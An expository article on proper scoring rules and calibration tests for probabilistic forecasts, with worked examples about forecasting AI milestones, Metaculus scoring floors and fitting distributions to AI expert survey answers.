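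The log score has neither property. Its penalty for a given error stays the same when the unit changes, but not when forecast and truth are swapped. When the forecast is too narrow, outcomes often fall where its density is tiny, and the penalty there grows with the square of the distance. When it is too wide, every outcome gets a somewhat low density, but none gets an extremely low one. The log score therefore penalises the wide forecast less for most of the families that Buchweitz and colleagues examined. It penalises both equally for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and penalises the narrow one less for the inverse gamma distribution.

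Whether an overconfident expert beats an underconfident one can therefore depend on the scoring rule. If one expert reports half the true standard deviation, an underconfident expert ties with that forecast on the log score by reporting about 3.5 times the true value, but on the CRPS by reporting only about 1.7 times.

A short contest may hide these effects. If one expert halves the standard deviation and the other doubles it, the narrow expert gets the better score on about 60% of single questions under either rule, because most outcomes land near the centre. The wide expert has the better log score on average only because the log score penalises the narrow expert's occasional misses so heavily. Even after 20 unrelated questions, the expert with the better expected score under each rule is ahead a little less than 80% of the time.

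The choice of scoring rule also changes the rankings of real forecasts. When Buchweitz and colleagues ranked models from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub by log score and by CRPS, the Hub's combined forecast came first both times, but one model rose from sixth on the log score to second on the CRPS, and another fell from fourth to eighth. Forecasters with relatively flat distributions generally ranked at least as high on the log score as on the CRPS, and those with sharp distributions showed the opposite pattern. The same was true in a retail sales forecasting competition. An organiser who picks forecasters by their CRPS may therefore choose a systematically overconfident panel.

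### When the centre is wrong as well

The CRPS is lenient toward overconfidence only while the forecaster's centre is nearly right.

| Forecast (truth: mean 0, standard deviation 1) | Log cost (nats) | CRPS cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation ½ | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Mean 0, complete certainty | infinite | 0.23 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
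| Mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation ½ | 2.81 | 0.38 |

Once the centre is off by more than about half a standard deviation, the CRPS also gives a better score to a forecaster who doubled her spread than to one who halved it. Errors of location and spread compound each other, especially under the log score, where the penalty for a narrow, off-centre forecast is more than twice the sum of the penalties for each error alone. A forecaster who doubts her central estimate can improve her expected score under both rules by widening her distribution to reflect that doubt.

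The row for complete certainty shows that the CRPS penalizes overconfidence only lightly when the central estimate is good. A forecast that puts all its probability on the true mean gets a better CRPS than one with the right spread around a mean that is one standard deviation off. The CRPS alone is therefore a weak test of whether AI experts understand the limits of their knowledge.

### Skewed arrival times

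Forecasts of arrival dates are usually skewed to the right, because an event can't happen before today but can be delayed for decades. Suppose two forecasters both give an AI milestone a median of 15 years from now and put the middle half of their probability in a range 10 years wide. The first uses a normal distribution, with quartiles at 10 and 20 years, which puts about 2% of the probability on dates already past. The second uses a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithm of the waiting time), with quartiles at 10.8 and 20.8 years.

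| Arrival | Log score, symmetric | Log score, skewed | CRPS in years, symmetric | CRPS in years, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | −3.8 | −4.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| After 25 years | −3.8 | −4.0 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| After 35 years | −6.6 | −5.3 | 15.8 | 14.3 |

The symmetric forecaster scores better if the milestone comes early, because she gave a 9% probability to arrival within 5 years and the skewed forecaster gave about 1%. He scores better if it takes more than 35 years, because he gave that a 4% probability and she gave it 0.33%. If it comes at 25 years, she gets the better log score because her density is slightly higher there, but he gets the better CRPS because more of his probability lies at later dates.

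If the skewed distribution is the true one, reporting the symmetric one worsens the expected log score by 0.24 nats, about half as much as a one-standard-deviation shift does. It raises the expected CRPS by about 0.09 years, from the 4.5 years that the true distribution would get. An error of skew barely changes the CRPS when the median and the middle half of the distribution are about right.

Skew also affects how the log score penalizes errors of location. The CRPS penalizes a shift of a given distance equally in either direction, whatever the shape of the distribution. Buchweitz and colleagues found that the log score gave better scores to a downward shift than to an upward one on right-skewed COVID-19 death forecasts. For the Gumbel distribution, a right-skewed curve that engineers use for floods, the penalty is 1.32 nats when the whole forecast is one standard deviation too late and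 0.56 when it is one standard deviation too early. The density falls steeply on the early side, so a forecast that is too late gives early outcomes almost no density. When an arrival date has this kind of skew, the log score therefore penalizes a forecast that is too late more than one that is equally too early.

### Rules that penalise one direction more

Some users want that kind of asymmetry, but would rather choose it themselves than have the shape of a curve determine it. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) gives the example of a policymaker who must act if employment falls below some level, and for whom an overly optimistic forecast is worse than an overly pessimistic one. Electricity producers likewise worry more about forecasts that miss low prices than about those that miss high ones. An agency that needs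 ten years to prepare for an AI milestone is in a similar position, because a forecast that puts the milestone too late may leave it unprepared.

Multiplying the penalty for errors in one direction would usually make a rule improper, because forecasters would shade their reports toward the direction with the smaller penalty. In 1994 Robert Winkler devised an asymmetric rule for single events that remains proper. It takes the negative of the Brier score, so that higher is better, and subtracts what a report of c, a chosen reference probability, would have scored. It then divides the difference by (1 − c)² if the forecaster reported more than c, and by c² otherwise.

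This score is still proper even though the divisor depends on her report. The divisor is constant for all reports on the same side of c as her belief, so reporting her belief gives the highest expected score among them. A report on the other side is further from her belief than c is, so she expects it to score worse than c, which scores zero. Her honest report never has a negative expected score, so it beats those reports too.

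If c = 20% and a milestone has a 30% true probability of arriving by 2035, reporting either 10% or 50% instead of 30% worsens the expected ordinary Brier score by 0.04. Under Winkler's version, reporting 50% worsens the expected score by 0.06, and reporting 10% worsens it by 0.77. Winkler's version therefore penalizes the forecaster who expects the milestone too late about twelve times as heavily as the one who expects it too early.

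Iacopini and colleagues extend Winkler's score to whole distributions by adding it up over every threshold, as the CRPS does with the Brier score. They prove that the resulting score is strictly proper for every c between 0 and 1, so an honest forecaster has no reason to change her report when the organisers change c. A value near 0 penalises forecasts more heavily when they are too high (on an arrival date, too late), a value near 1 penalises them more heavily when they are too low, and ½ treats both errors equally. The choice of c affects only the ranking of wrong forecasts, so organisers who pick c after seeing the outcomes can favour some forecasters over others.

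### Scoring rules and tests of calibration

The best evidence on the errors that real experts make comes from structured expert judgment, a method for getting probability distributions from specialists when data are scarce. In its most common version, Roger Cooke's Classical Model, experts state the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for unknown quantities in their field, and sometimes the quartiles too. They do the same for calibration questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Two recent papers analyse a collection of 49 such studies that Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) also used.

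Both papers rely on the probability integral transform, which gives, for each question, the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the true value fell. If an expert gave a quantity a 30% chance of being at most 12, and it turned out to be 12, the percentile is 30. Over many questions, a calibrated expert's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. The percentiles cluster at both ends if the expert is overconfident, in the middle if the expert is underconfident, and toward the top if the expert always guesses too low.

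A calibration test measures how unlikely the observed percentiles would be if they came from an even spread, and a low p-value counts against the expert. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the observed and the even spread. The Cramér-von Mises test adds up the squared gap over the whole range, and the Anderson-Darling test does the same with more weight on the ends, where overconfidence shows. The Classical Model's chi-square test only counts how many true values fell into each of the four bands set by the expert's quantiles, which should hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of them.

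None of these tests is a scoring rule of the kind described so far, because none rewards sharpness. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) gives an example in which a calibration test and a scoring rule rank two experts differently. Each expert makes 1,000 forecasts of rain, a hundred at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days when she gives a probability below 50% and on 99% of the others. The first expert does better on a calibration test, but the second has the better average Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17. Nane and Cooke take this as a warning that equal or better scores needn't mean equal or better quality. But the Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones, and the second expert, though underconfident, does that far better.

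### A CRPS that isn't the CRPS

Nane and Cooke scored 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts on 580 quantities. Each expert had answered between 7 and 21 calibration questions. Because the quantities came in many different units, the two authors replaced each true value with its percentile v, written as a fraction, and scored that against an even spread from 0 to 1. The score works out to

1/3 − v + v²,

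which is lowest, and so best, at v = ½. They then turned an expert's total into a p-value, as in the other tests.

Their finding that the CRPS is insensitive to location bias applies to this transformed version. It treats the 40th and 60th percentiles alike, so an expert whose forecasts always place the true value at the 40th percentile scores the same as one whose forecasts place it half the time at the 40th and half at the 60th, even though the first always guesses too high. The ordinary CRPS is sensitive to location, since a shift of one standard deviation worsens the score by 0.27.

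Across all 526 experts, the transformed CRPS gave higher p-values than the chi-square test, with log geometric means of −2.76 and −3.47 respectively. Among the 70 experts whose medians were too high exactly as often as too low, the difference was much smaller, with log geometric means of −2.50 and −2.68.

The transformed version isn't proper either, as Nane and Cooke acknowledge. A calibrated expert averages 1/6, but one who gives absurdly wide distributions around a sensible median gets close to 1/12, the best possible score. The transformed version therefore rewards underconfidence, whereas the ordinary CRPS, when the centre is right, penalises overconfidence less than underconfidence. When a writer says that "the CRPS" performed badly on expert judgments, it is worth checking which version they mean.

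*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compares this transformed CRPS with the four tests of calibration on 6,864 estimates by 530 experts from the same 49 studies. All the measures except the chi-square test need an exact percentile for each true value, so the researchers had to fill in each expert's distribution between and beyond the stated quantiles. They did this once by spreading probability evenly within each band and once by fitting a smooth curve called the Metalog.

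| Measure | Experts with p above 5%, even bands | Experts with p above 5%, smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 27% | 27% |
| Transformed CRPS | 32% | 18% |
| Anderson-Darling | 46% | 17% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 58% | 49% |
| Cramér-von Mises | 62% | 48% |

The pass rates differ so much mainly because the measures treat the tails differently. To check this, Rongen and colleagues simulated a calibrated, an overconfident, an underconfident and a location-biased expert 10,000 times each, with 5 to 50 questions. The transformed CRPS was the quickest to detect overconfidence, followed by the chi-square and Anderson-Darling tests, while the remaining two measures were slow. But the transformed CRPS failed to detect the location-biased expert, whom the other four measures detected to some degree. Rongen and colleagues advise against the transformed CRPS and recommend the chi-square test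 as the default.

### How overconfident the experts were

Nearly three-quarters of the experts fail the recommended test, although the questions were about their own fields. Passing doesn't prove much, because the tests are weak with so few questions. If four of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% intervals, two on each side, and the other six split evenly around her medians, the chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.10 and she passes.

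Most of the failures come from overconfidence. In both papers, the percentiles of the true values cluster near 0 and 100, and Nane and Cooke describe underconfidence as relatively rare. They print every percentile for one of the 49 studies, in which 20 experts on ice sheets each answered 16 calibration questions. About 40% of the true values fell outside the experts' 90% intervals, when only 10% should have. A forecaster with the right centre would get nearly the same result by halving the correct standard deviation, so the halving example is about the size of error that specialists make.

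Besides giving intervals that were too narrow, the experts in that study tended to make the same errors. Differences between the questions accounted for 55% of the variation in the percentiles, and differences between the experts for less than 2%. Nearly the whole panel was too high on some questions and too low on others. Adding more experts of the same kind would have done little to correct these errors. A panel of AI experts who all answer the same few questions has the same weakness.

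## Tail mass and zero probabilities

Forecasters have given almost no probability to some AI results that then occurred, and proper scoring rules differ most in how they score such results. In the first example, Ana put all her probability on benchmark scores between 20 and 100, while Ben spread his evenly from 0 to 100. If the best system scores 15, Ben's log score is −4.6 and Ana's is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, because she gave that result no probability. The other rules give her bad but finite scores. Her CRPS is 30.3 and Ben's is 20.6, and the interval score is 280 for her 80% interval and 80 for his.

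Ana's average log score will stay at minus infinity however well she answers a thousand other questions. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so a single zero on something that happens adds at most 0.001 to an average over a thousand questions. The CRPS has no fixed maximum, but each unit of the range adds at most 1 to it, so on a scale from 0 to 100 it can't exceed 100.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.980, one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, and one who gave it zero scores 1. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% but reports zero worsens her expected score by only 0.0001. For a rare catastrophe, the Brier score therefore gives forecasters almost no reason to work out whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

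### Is an infinite penalty fair?

The argument for it is that a forecaster who really gives an event zero probability is claiming that no evidence could persuade her it will happen, because evidence multiplies her odds and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. If the event then happens, it refutes her forecast rather than just showing it to be inaccurate. The arithmetic of the log score supports the same conclusion. The sum of a forecaster's log scores is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, so if she gave one of those outcomes zero probability, she gave the whole sequence zero probability.

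The argument against an infinite penalty is that many recorded zeros don't reflect a belief that the outcome is impossible. A survey that accepts only whole percentages turns 0.3% into 0. Someone dragging a slider may leave out part of the range without thinking about it, and an expert who gives 0% to human extinction may only mean that the risk is too small to bother with. Computer forecasts can contain accidental zeros too. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) uses rainfall forecasts that each consist of 51 runs of a weather model. Taken literally, such a forecast gives zero probability to more rain than the wettest run produced, although 51 runs can't show that heavier rain is impossible. Infinite scores also make ranking useless, since two forecasters who each gave 0% to something that happened tie at minus infinity, even if one of them is far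 better on everything else.

Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends mostly on the form forecasters fill in. The infinite penalty is defensible if they can enter very small probabilities and know how a zero will affect their score. If the form accepts only whole percentages, the penalty falls mainly on forecasters who rounded a small probability down to zero.

### Floors, and whether they keep the score proper

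Organisers usually avoid infinite scores by setting a floor on the probabilities they score. For a single event, the simplest method is clipping, which raises any probability below a small number ε to ε and lowers any probability above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The worst possible log score is then ln ε, which is −4.6 for a floor of 1%, −6.9 for 0.1% and −9.2 for 0.01%.

Clipping keeps the log score proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster whose belief is below the floor gets her best expected score at the floor, and clipping raises her honest report to that value. It does the same to any other report below the floor. With a floor of 0.1%, the score therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance from one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance.

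If organisers raise low probabilities to a floor, they also have to lower high probabilities to a matching ceiling. Suppose they raise low probabilities to 1% but leave a report of 100% alone. A forecaster who believes an event has a 2% chance expects a log score of −0.098 if she reports 2%. If she reports zero, she expects −0.092, because her report is scored as 1% when the event happens and she gets a perfect score when it doesn't. She does better by reporting zero whenever her belief is below about 2.7%, so the rule is improper.

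The same problem arises with densities. If a site raises a forecaster's density to some minimum wherever it falls short and doesn't lower it elsewhere, she can move her own probability to the centre and let the site fill in the tails. The site can avoid this by accepting only distributions that already meet the minimum and still add up to 100%. The log score stays strictly proper among those distributions. A forecaster whose tails are thinner than the rules allow does best by reporting the minimum there and scaling down the rest of her distribution slightly to keep the total at 100%.

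Another common repair is to mix in a little of a uniform distribution. The site records

(1 − ε) × her forecast + ε × uniform,

so no outcome has a density below ε times the uniform one. This isn't quite proper, because a forecaster can gain by undoing the mixture in advance. Suppose she believes an event has a 10% chance and the site mixes in 1% of an even bet. An honest report becomes 10.4%, so she should report 9.6%, which the site turns into 10%. Honesty costs her only 0.0001 nats here. The distortion matters more near the floor, where anyone whose belief is below 0.5% should report zero. If the site shows her the mixed forecast while she is making it, she can adjust it until it matches her belief, and the problem disappears for any belief above the floor.

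The height of the floor can decide which forecaster wins. Suppose we score A's narrow forecast and B's wide one from the earlier example, with results of 52 on five benchmarks and 75 on a sixth. We measure density on a scale where the range from 0 to 100 has length 1, so a flat forecast has density 1 and a log score of zero. To compare floors, we add each one to both forecasters' densities before taking logarithms.

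| Floor added to the density | Worst possible log score | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | minus infinity | −0.07 | 0.74 |
| 0.0001 | −9.2 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

B leads for floors below about 0.004, and A leads above that. The floor determines how much one terrible forecast counts against many good ones, so organisers should choose it before the results come in.

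### The floors on Metaculus

Metaculus uses the last floor in that table. For questions about a quantity, it defines the log score as ln(pdf(outcome)), where pdf is the forecaster's density, and adds a uniform distribution of height 0.01 to every forecast. It also caps the density at about 35, which limits the score of a very sharp forecast.

Its Baseline score compares this log score with that of a flat forecast, which gets zero. Each nat is worth 50 points. The worst possible Baseline score on a quantity is −230, which is 50 × ln 0.01, and the best is +183. A would get about −230 for the result of 75 and about +100 for each result of 52, while B would get about −20 and +49. The Peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question, can fall to −408 if she is at the floor and all the others are at the cap.

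For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The Baseline score is then 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened, and it ranges from −897 to +99.9. A forecaster therefore needs nine almost perfect forecasts to offset one with the lowest score. If she averages +13 per question, which was the average for both kinds of question as of November 2023, she needs about 69 yes-or-no questions to recover from the worst yes-or-no score, but only about 18 questions on quantities to recover from the worst score on those. Someone who is certain that a benchmark score won't pass 90 therefore risks far more on a yes-or-no question about 90 than on a question about the score itself.

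Metaculus describes the log score for quantities as proper, but if it adds the uniform part after a forecaster has drawn her curve, she has an incentive to draw a sharper curve than she believes. The incentive is slight because the addition lowers an honest forecaster's score by at most ln 1.01, or about half a Baseline point.

### Scoring only the disasters

People who care about extreme events may want to judge forecasters only on the occasions when one occurred. Public discussion already does this. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point to the attention paid to economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and to the Italian seismologists convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning of the L'Aquila earthquake. Italy's supreme court acquitted the seismologists in 2015.

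Selecting cases by their outcome makes any proper score improper. If a forecaster's penalty counts only when a catastrophe happens, she should always report 100%. More generally, if the organisers multiply a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, a forecaster who believes the density is q(y) does best by reporting a density proportional to w(y) × q(y). If the weight is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, her best report puts all her probability above the threshold. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how forecasters are tempted to predict disaster because nobody checks the forecast if the disaster doesn't happen, and they look prescient if it does.

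Lerch and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and larger noise. Overall, the outcomes followed a standard normal distribution. An ideal forecaster knew the signal and reported the correct distribution. An uninformed forecaster reported the standard normal every time. An extremist knew the signal but shifted every forecast upward by 2.5.

| Forecaster | Log score, all cases | Log score, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes |
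|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −1.22 | −2.30 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Uninformed | −1.42 | −3.03 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. This happens only when outcomes are hard to predict; if the signal is strong enough, the ideal forecaster is the best on the extreme cases too.

Analysts can avoid this problem by sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, they can select every case in which a forecaster gave an extreme outcome at least a 20% chance and check how often that outcome occurred.

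### Weighted scores that stay proper

A score can stress the tail and remain proper if the weight goes on the thresholds instead of the outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(t) (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt.

Setting w(t) to 1 above 70 and 0 below emphasizes benchmark results above 70. Every forecast is still scored, whatever the result, because even a result of 52 shows that the benchmark score did not pass 80. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) gives an equivalent method, which here means raising every value below 70 to 70 in both the forecast and the outcome, then computing the ordinary CRPS.

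When the result is 75, A's weighted score is 5.0 and B's is 4.4. When it is 52, A scores 0.00 and B scores 0.03, a small penalty for the 9% chance he gave to results above 70. Over the six benchmarks, B averages 0.75 and A 0.83, so B leads, whereas the ordinary CRPS put A ahead. According to *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), a forecast gets the best expected score under a one-sided threshold like this only if it matches the true distribution above the threshold; errors below it are not penalized.

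The censored likelihood score does the same job for the log score. If the outcome is above the threshold, the forecaster gets the logarithm of her density there. If it is below, she gets the logarithm of the total probability she put below the threshold. If the outcome is 75, A and B get their ordinary log scores. If it is 52, A scores practically zero and B scores −0.10. The censored score is the log score for whether the outcome passes the threshold plus, when it does, the log score for where above the threshold it lands. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) notes that a sum of proper scores is proper, so the censored score is proper too.

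The conditional likelihood score is the censored score without the part about whether the outcome passes the threshold. It is still proper, but it depends only on the shape of the tail, so a forecaster who gave an extreme outcome a 1% chance can get the same score as one who gave it 50%. Allen notes that the score is undefined when a forecast puts zero probability in the region. For such a forecast, the censored score gives an infinite penalty if the outcome falls there, while the threshold-weighted CRPS stays finite.

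In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, both weighted scores restored the correct ranking, with the ideal forecaster ahead of the extremist. The threshold-weighted CRPS, where lower is better, was 0.018 for the ideal forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. The censored scores, where higher is better, were −0.16 and −2.2, respectively.

The same researchers doubt that weighting helps much in practice. When they tested how reliably each score could distinguish a true normal distribution from a heavier-tailed rival, the unweighted log score often did better, even for thresholds far out in the tail. They attribute this to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which implies that when one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test between them uses the likelihood of all the data. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that a user may care only about one region,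 and that a forecast can be good there and poor elsewhere. The user would reject such a forecast on an unweighted score but could identify its value with a weighted one. The unweighted log score is the safer default for AI forecasters, who have few questions to score, because it uses information from every result, including the ordinary ones.

### A limit on every proper score

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that for any proper scoring rule, weighted or not, some forecast with the wrong kind of tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

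The proof hides a heavy tail inside a good forecast. Let Q be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail, and let M be a mixture with a small share λ of H and the rest of Q. However small λ is, the heavy component dominates far enough out, so M has the wrong tail. As before, S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for reporting P when the truth is Q. An expected penalty under M is the same mixture of expected penalties under H and Q, so

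(1 − λ) S(M, Q) = S(M, M) − λ S(M, H).

Because the rule is proper, M is the best report when M is true, so S(M, M) ≤ S(Q, M). Likewise, S(M, H) ≥ S(H, H). Substituting both, splitting S(Q, M) in the same way and rearranging gives

S(M, Q) − S(Q, Q) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(Q, H) − S(H, H)].

The bracket doesn't depend on λ, so if it is finite, the cost of the wrong tail shrinks to zero along with λ.

The log score gives an even simpler bound. If M contains 0.1% of H, its density is at least 99.9% of the true density everywhere, so it can't score more than about 0.001 nats per question worse than the true distribution. Suppose the truth is a standard normal and H is a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. M then gives an outcome more than 10 standard deviations above the centre a probability of about 1 in 30,000, while the true probability is less than 1 in 10²³. At 0.001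 nats per question, the truth's expected lead takes at least 3,000 questions to reach odds of 20 to one.

The theorem allows some bad tails to get bad scores. Under the log score, for example, a forecaster who gives zero density to a region where outcomes sometimes fall has an infinitely bad expected score. But no expected score can reliably identify a property of the extreme tail, such as the largest possible outcome or how fast probability declines with distance. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need something less extreme. A proper score can grade a high quantile, such as the level that an outcome has a 1% chance of passing, and also the average loss beyond that level if the forecaster states both. The probability of passing a fixed threshold is a forecast of a single event, so the Brier and log scores grade it in the usual way.

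### Checking the tails directly

Allen and colleagues show that using several scoring rules at once doesn't get around the theorem. They propose testing the tail for calibration instead, with two checks on the outcomes above a high threshold t.

The occurrence check counts the outcomes above t and divides by the number the forecaster expected, which is the sum of her probabilities of passing t. The ratio should be close to 1. The severity check takes each outcome y above t and computes

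(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

the percentile, written as a fraction, at which it fell within the part of her forecast above t. These percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecast is tail calibrated if both checks hold in the limit as t rises toward the highest possible outcome. Both are necessary, because a forecaster can have the right shape above t and still make passing t ten times too unlikely.

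Across the six benchmarks, B expected 0.55 results above the threshold of 70, and A expected 0.0002. One result was above it, so the occurrence ratio is 1.8 for B and more than 5,000 for A. That result, 75, fell at the 48th percentile of the part of B's forecast above 70 and at the 99th percentile of the same part of A's, but a single result can't show whether the percentiles are evenly spread.

Allen and colleagues tried the method on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts from 112 European weather stations. They corrected the raw forecasts once with a logistic distribution and once with a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows heavier tails. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, so an organiser who looked only at the CRPS would have picked it. But its tails were much too light, and it decisively failed both the occurrence and severity checks at 10 and 15 millimetres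 of rain. The extreme value version did far better. At 15 millimetres it comfortably passed the severity check (p = 0.83) and was borderline on occurrence (p = 0.04).

Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration doesn't reward sharpness. It also can't rank two forecasters who both fail the test. Testing it requires many extreme outcomes, and the rainfall data included about 400 measurements above 15 millimetres.

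Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, apply scoring rules to ratios of the largest observations instead of to the whole forecast. They divide each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest. If the data have a heavy tail, then far enough out the chance that a ratio exceeds x is close to x^(−1/γ), where γ is the tail index. Doubling x therefore cuts the chance to about a half when γ is 1 and to about a quarter when γ is ½. Each forecast implies a value of γ, and the log score of the ratios shows which value fits best.

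The theorem doesn't apply to this method because the threshold rises as the data accumulate. A heavy component with a 0.1% share barely affects the whole distribution, but it makes up almost all the probability beyond a high enough threshold. The method also doesn't reward exaggeration the way scoring only disasters does, because it scores the shape of the tail given that an outcome is extreme. It is therefore proper only for that shape and can't assess how likely an extreme outcome is.

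It also needs a lot of data. The theory assumes heavy tails and independent observations from one distribution. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger simulated samples with a true index of 1 and checked how often that value got a better log score than 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 observations, the true value showed no clear tendency to score best, even far out in the tail. With 100,000, it scored best every time for one family of distributions, but for the other it did so consistently only far out in the tail. No AI forecasting tournament has close to that many outcomes, and related AI results aren't independent. Organisers who care about extreme AI outcomes will learn more by asking for the probability of passing a few fixed thresholds than by grading the shape of the tail.

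## Turning survey answers into a distribution that can be scored

Most surveys of AI experts collect between two and five numbers from each person, which is too few to define a distribution. The research project AI Impacts has run the largest of these surveys since 2016. It asks for three numbers per milestone, either the years by which the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving or the chance that it arrives within each of three fixed periods. To use the CRPS or the log score, an analyst has to supply the rest of the curve.

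### Fitting a curve to three points

Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, describe the usual method. The analyst picks a family of curves with a few adjustable parameters, and a computer finds the parameter values that bring the curve closest to the expert's answers. If she gave probability pᵢ to arrival by year tᵢ, and F is the cumulative distribution of the curve, a least-squares fit minimises

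Σ (F(tᵢ) − pᵢ)².

The analyst, not the expert, chooses the family of distributions, but usually avoids one that conflicts with the expert's answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used the gamma family in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The gamma density is proportional to t^(k−1)e^(−t/θ), where k sets the curve's shape and θ sets its scale along the time axis.

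Suppose an expert gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. (The median answers for human-level AI in the 2023 survey were close to this, at 5, 20 and 50 years.) A gamma curve fitted to these points by least squares has k = 1.35 and θ = 20 years. A lognormal curve fitted the same way has a median of 19 years and a standard deviation of 0.96 on the logarithm of the waiting time.

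| | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 5 years (she said 10%) | 11% | 8% |
| Chance within 20 years (she said 50%) | 49% | 52% |
| Chance within 60 years (she said 90%) | 91% | 88% |
| Chance within 2 years | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Chance after more than 100 years | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Log score if it arrives after 1 year | −4.0 | −5.6 |
| Log score if it arrives after 20 years | −3.9 | −3.9 |
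| Log score if it arrives after 150 years | −8.2 − 1.5 = −9.7 | −8.2 |

Both curves stay within about two percentage points of her answers, and they earn the same log score if the milestone arrives at 20 years. They differ in the tails, which the survey questions didn't cover. The gamma curve gives nearly four times as much probability as the lognormal to arrival within 2 years, but only about a third as much to a wait of more than 100 years. If the milestone arrives at 1 year or at 150 years, her log score will differ by about 1.6 nats depending on which family the analyst chose.

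The late tails differ because the two families imply different chances of arrival after a long wait. If the milestone hasn't arrived after 100 years, the gamma curve gives it a 4.7% chance of arriving in the following year, and that chance rises toward 5% as the wait goes on. Under the lognormal curve, the chance is 2.2% and falling. An expert might well have a view on which is more sensible, but her three answers don't reveal it.

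### Whether the curve should pass through the points

A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match two stated points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey and found that the typical fit was acceptable but that more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst of them, the curve matched two answers but was far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. If the event did not happen in that time, the respondent's own answer would get a log score of −2.3 and the curve would get about −8.5.

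Adamczewski blames the least-squares criterion, which treats a gap of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. He prefers to minimise

−Σ [pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))],

which is the log score the curve would expect at each date if the respondent's probabilities were right, with the sign reversed. It penalises a curve heavily for turning a 10% doubt into almost none. He also tried flexible curves, built by interpolation, that pass through all three points.

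Neither change made much difference to the pooled forecast, and nor did using two other standard families of curves, the Weibull and the generalised gamma. Adamczewski suggests that this is because most of the individual fits were already acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand it. The choice of curve therefore matters little for estimating the group's median date, but it matters more for scoring individuals, because respondents with badly fitted curves would be graded on beliefs that contradict their answers.

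He thinks a curve should at least pass through the points the expert gave. Mikkola and colleagues report a case for the opposite view. Experts' numbers are imprecise, so analysts often ask for more of them than they need to fit the chosen family of curves. They then accept a curve that doesn't match every number exactly, hoping it represents the expert's knowledge more faithfully than any exact fit. That is reasonable when the misses are small, as they are in the table above, but not when the fit turns 90% into 99.98%. The simplest remedy is to show the expert the fitted curve and let her correct it. AI Impacts' respondents typed numbers into boxes and were never shown the fitted curves.

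### The same experts, asked in two ways

The AI Impacts surveys produce different curves depending on whether they ask experts for a year or for a probability. The curves should match, because an expert whose median arrival date is 40 years away must also think the chance of arrival within 40 years is 50%. In 2016, researchers who were asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the chance that it would exist within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, quotes these figures from the survey's organisers.

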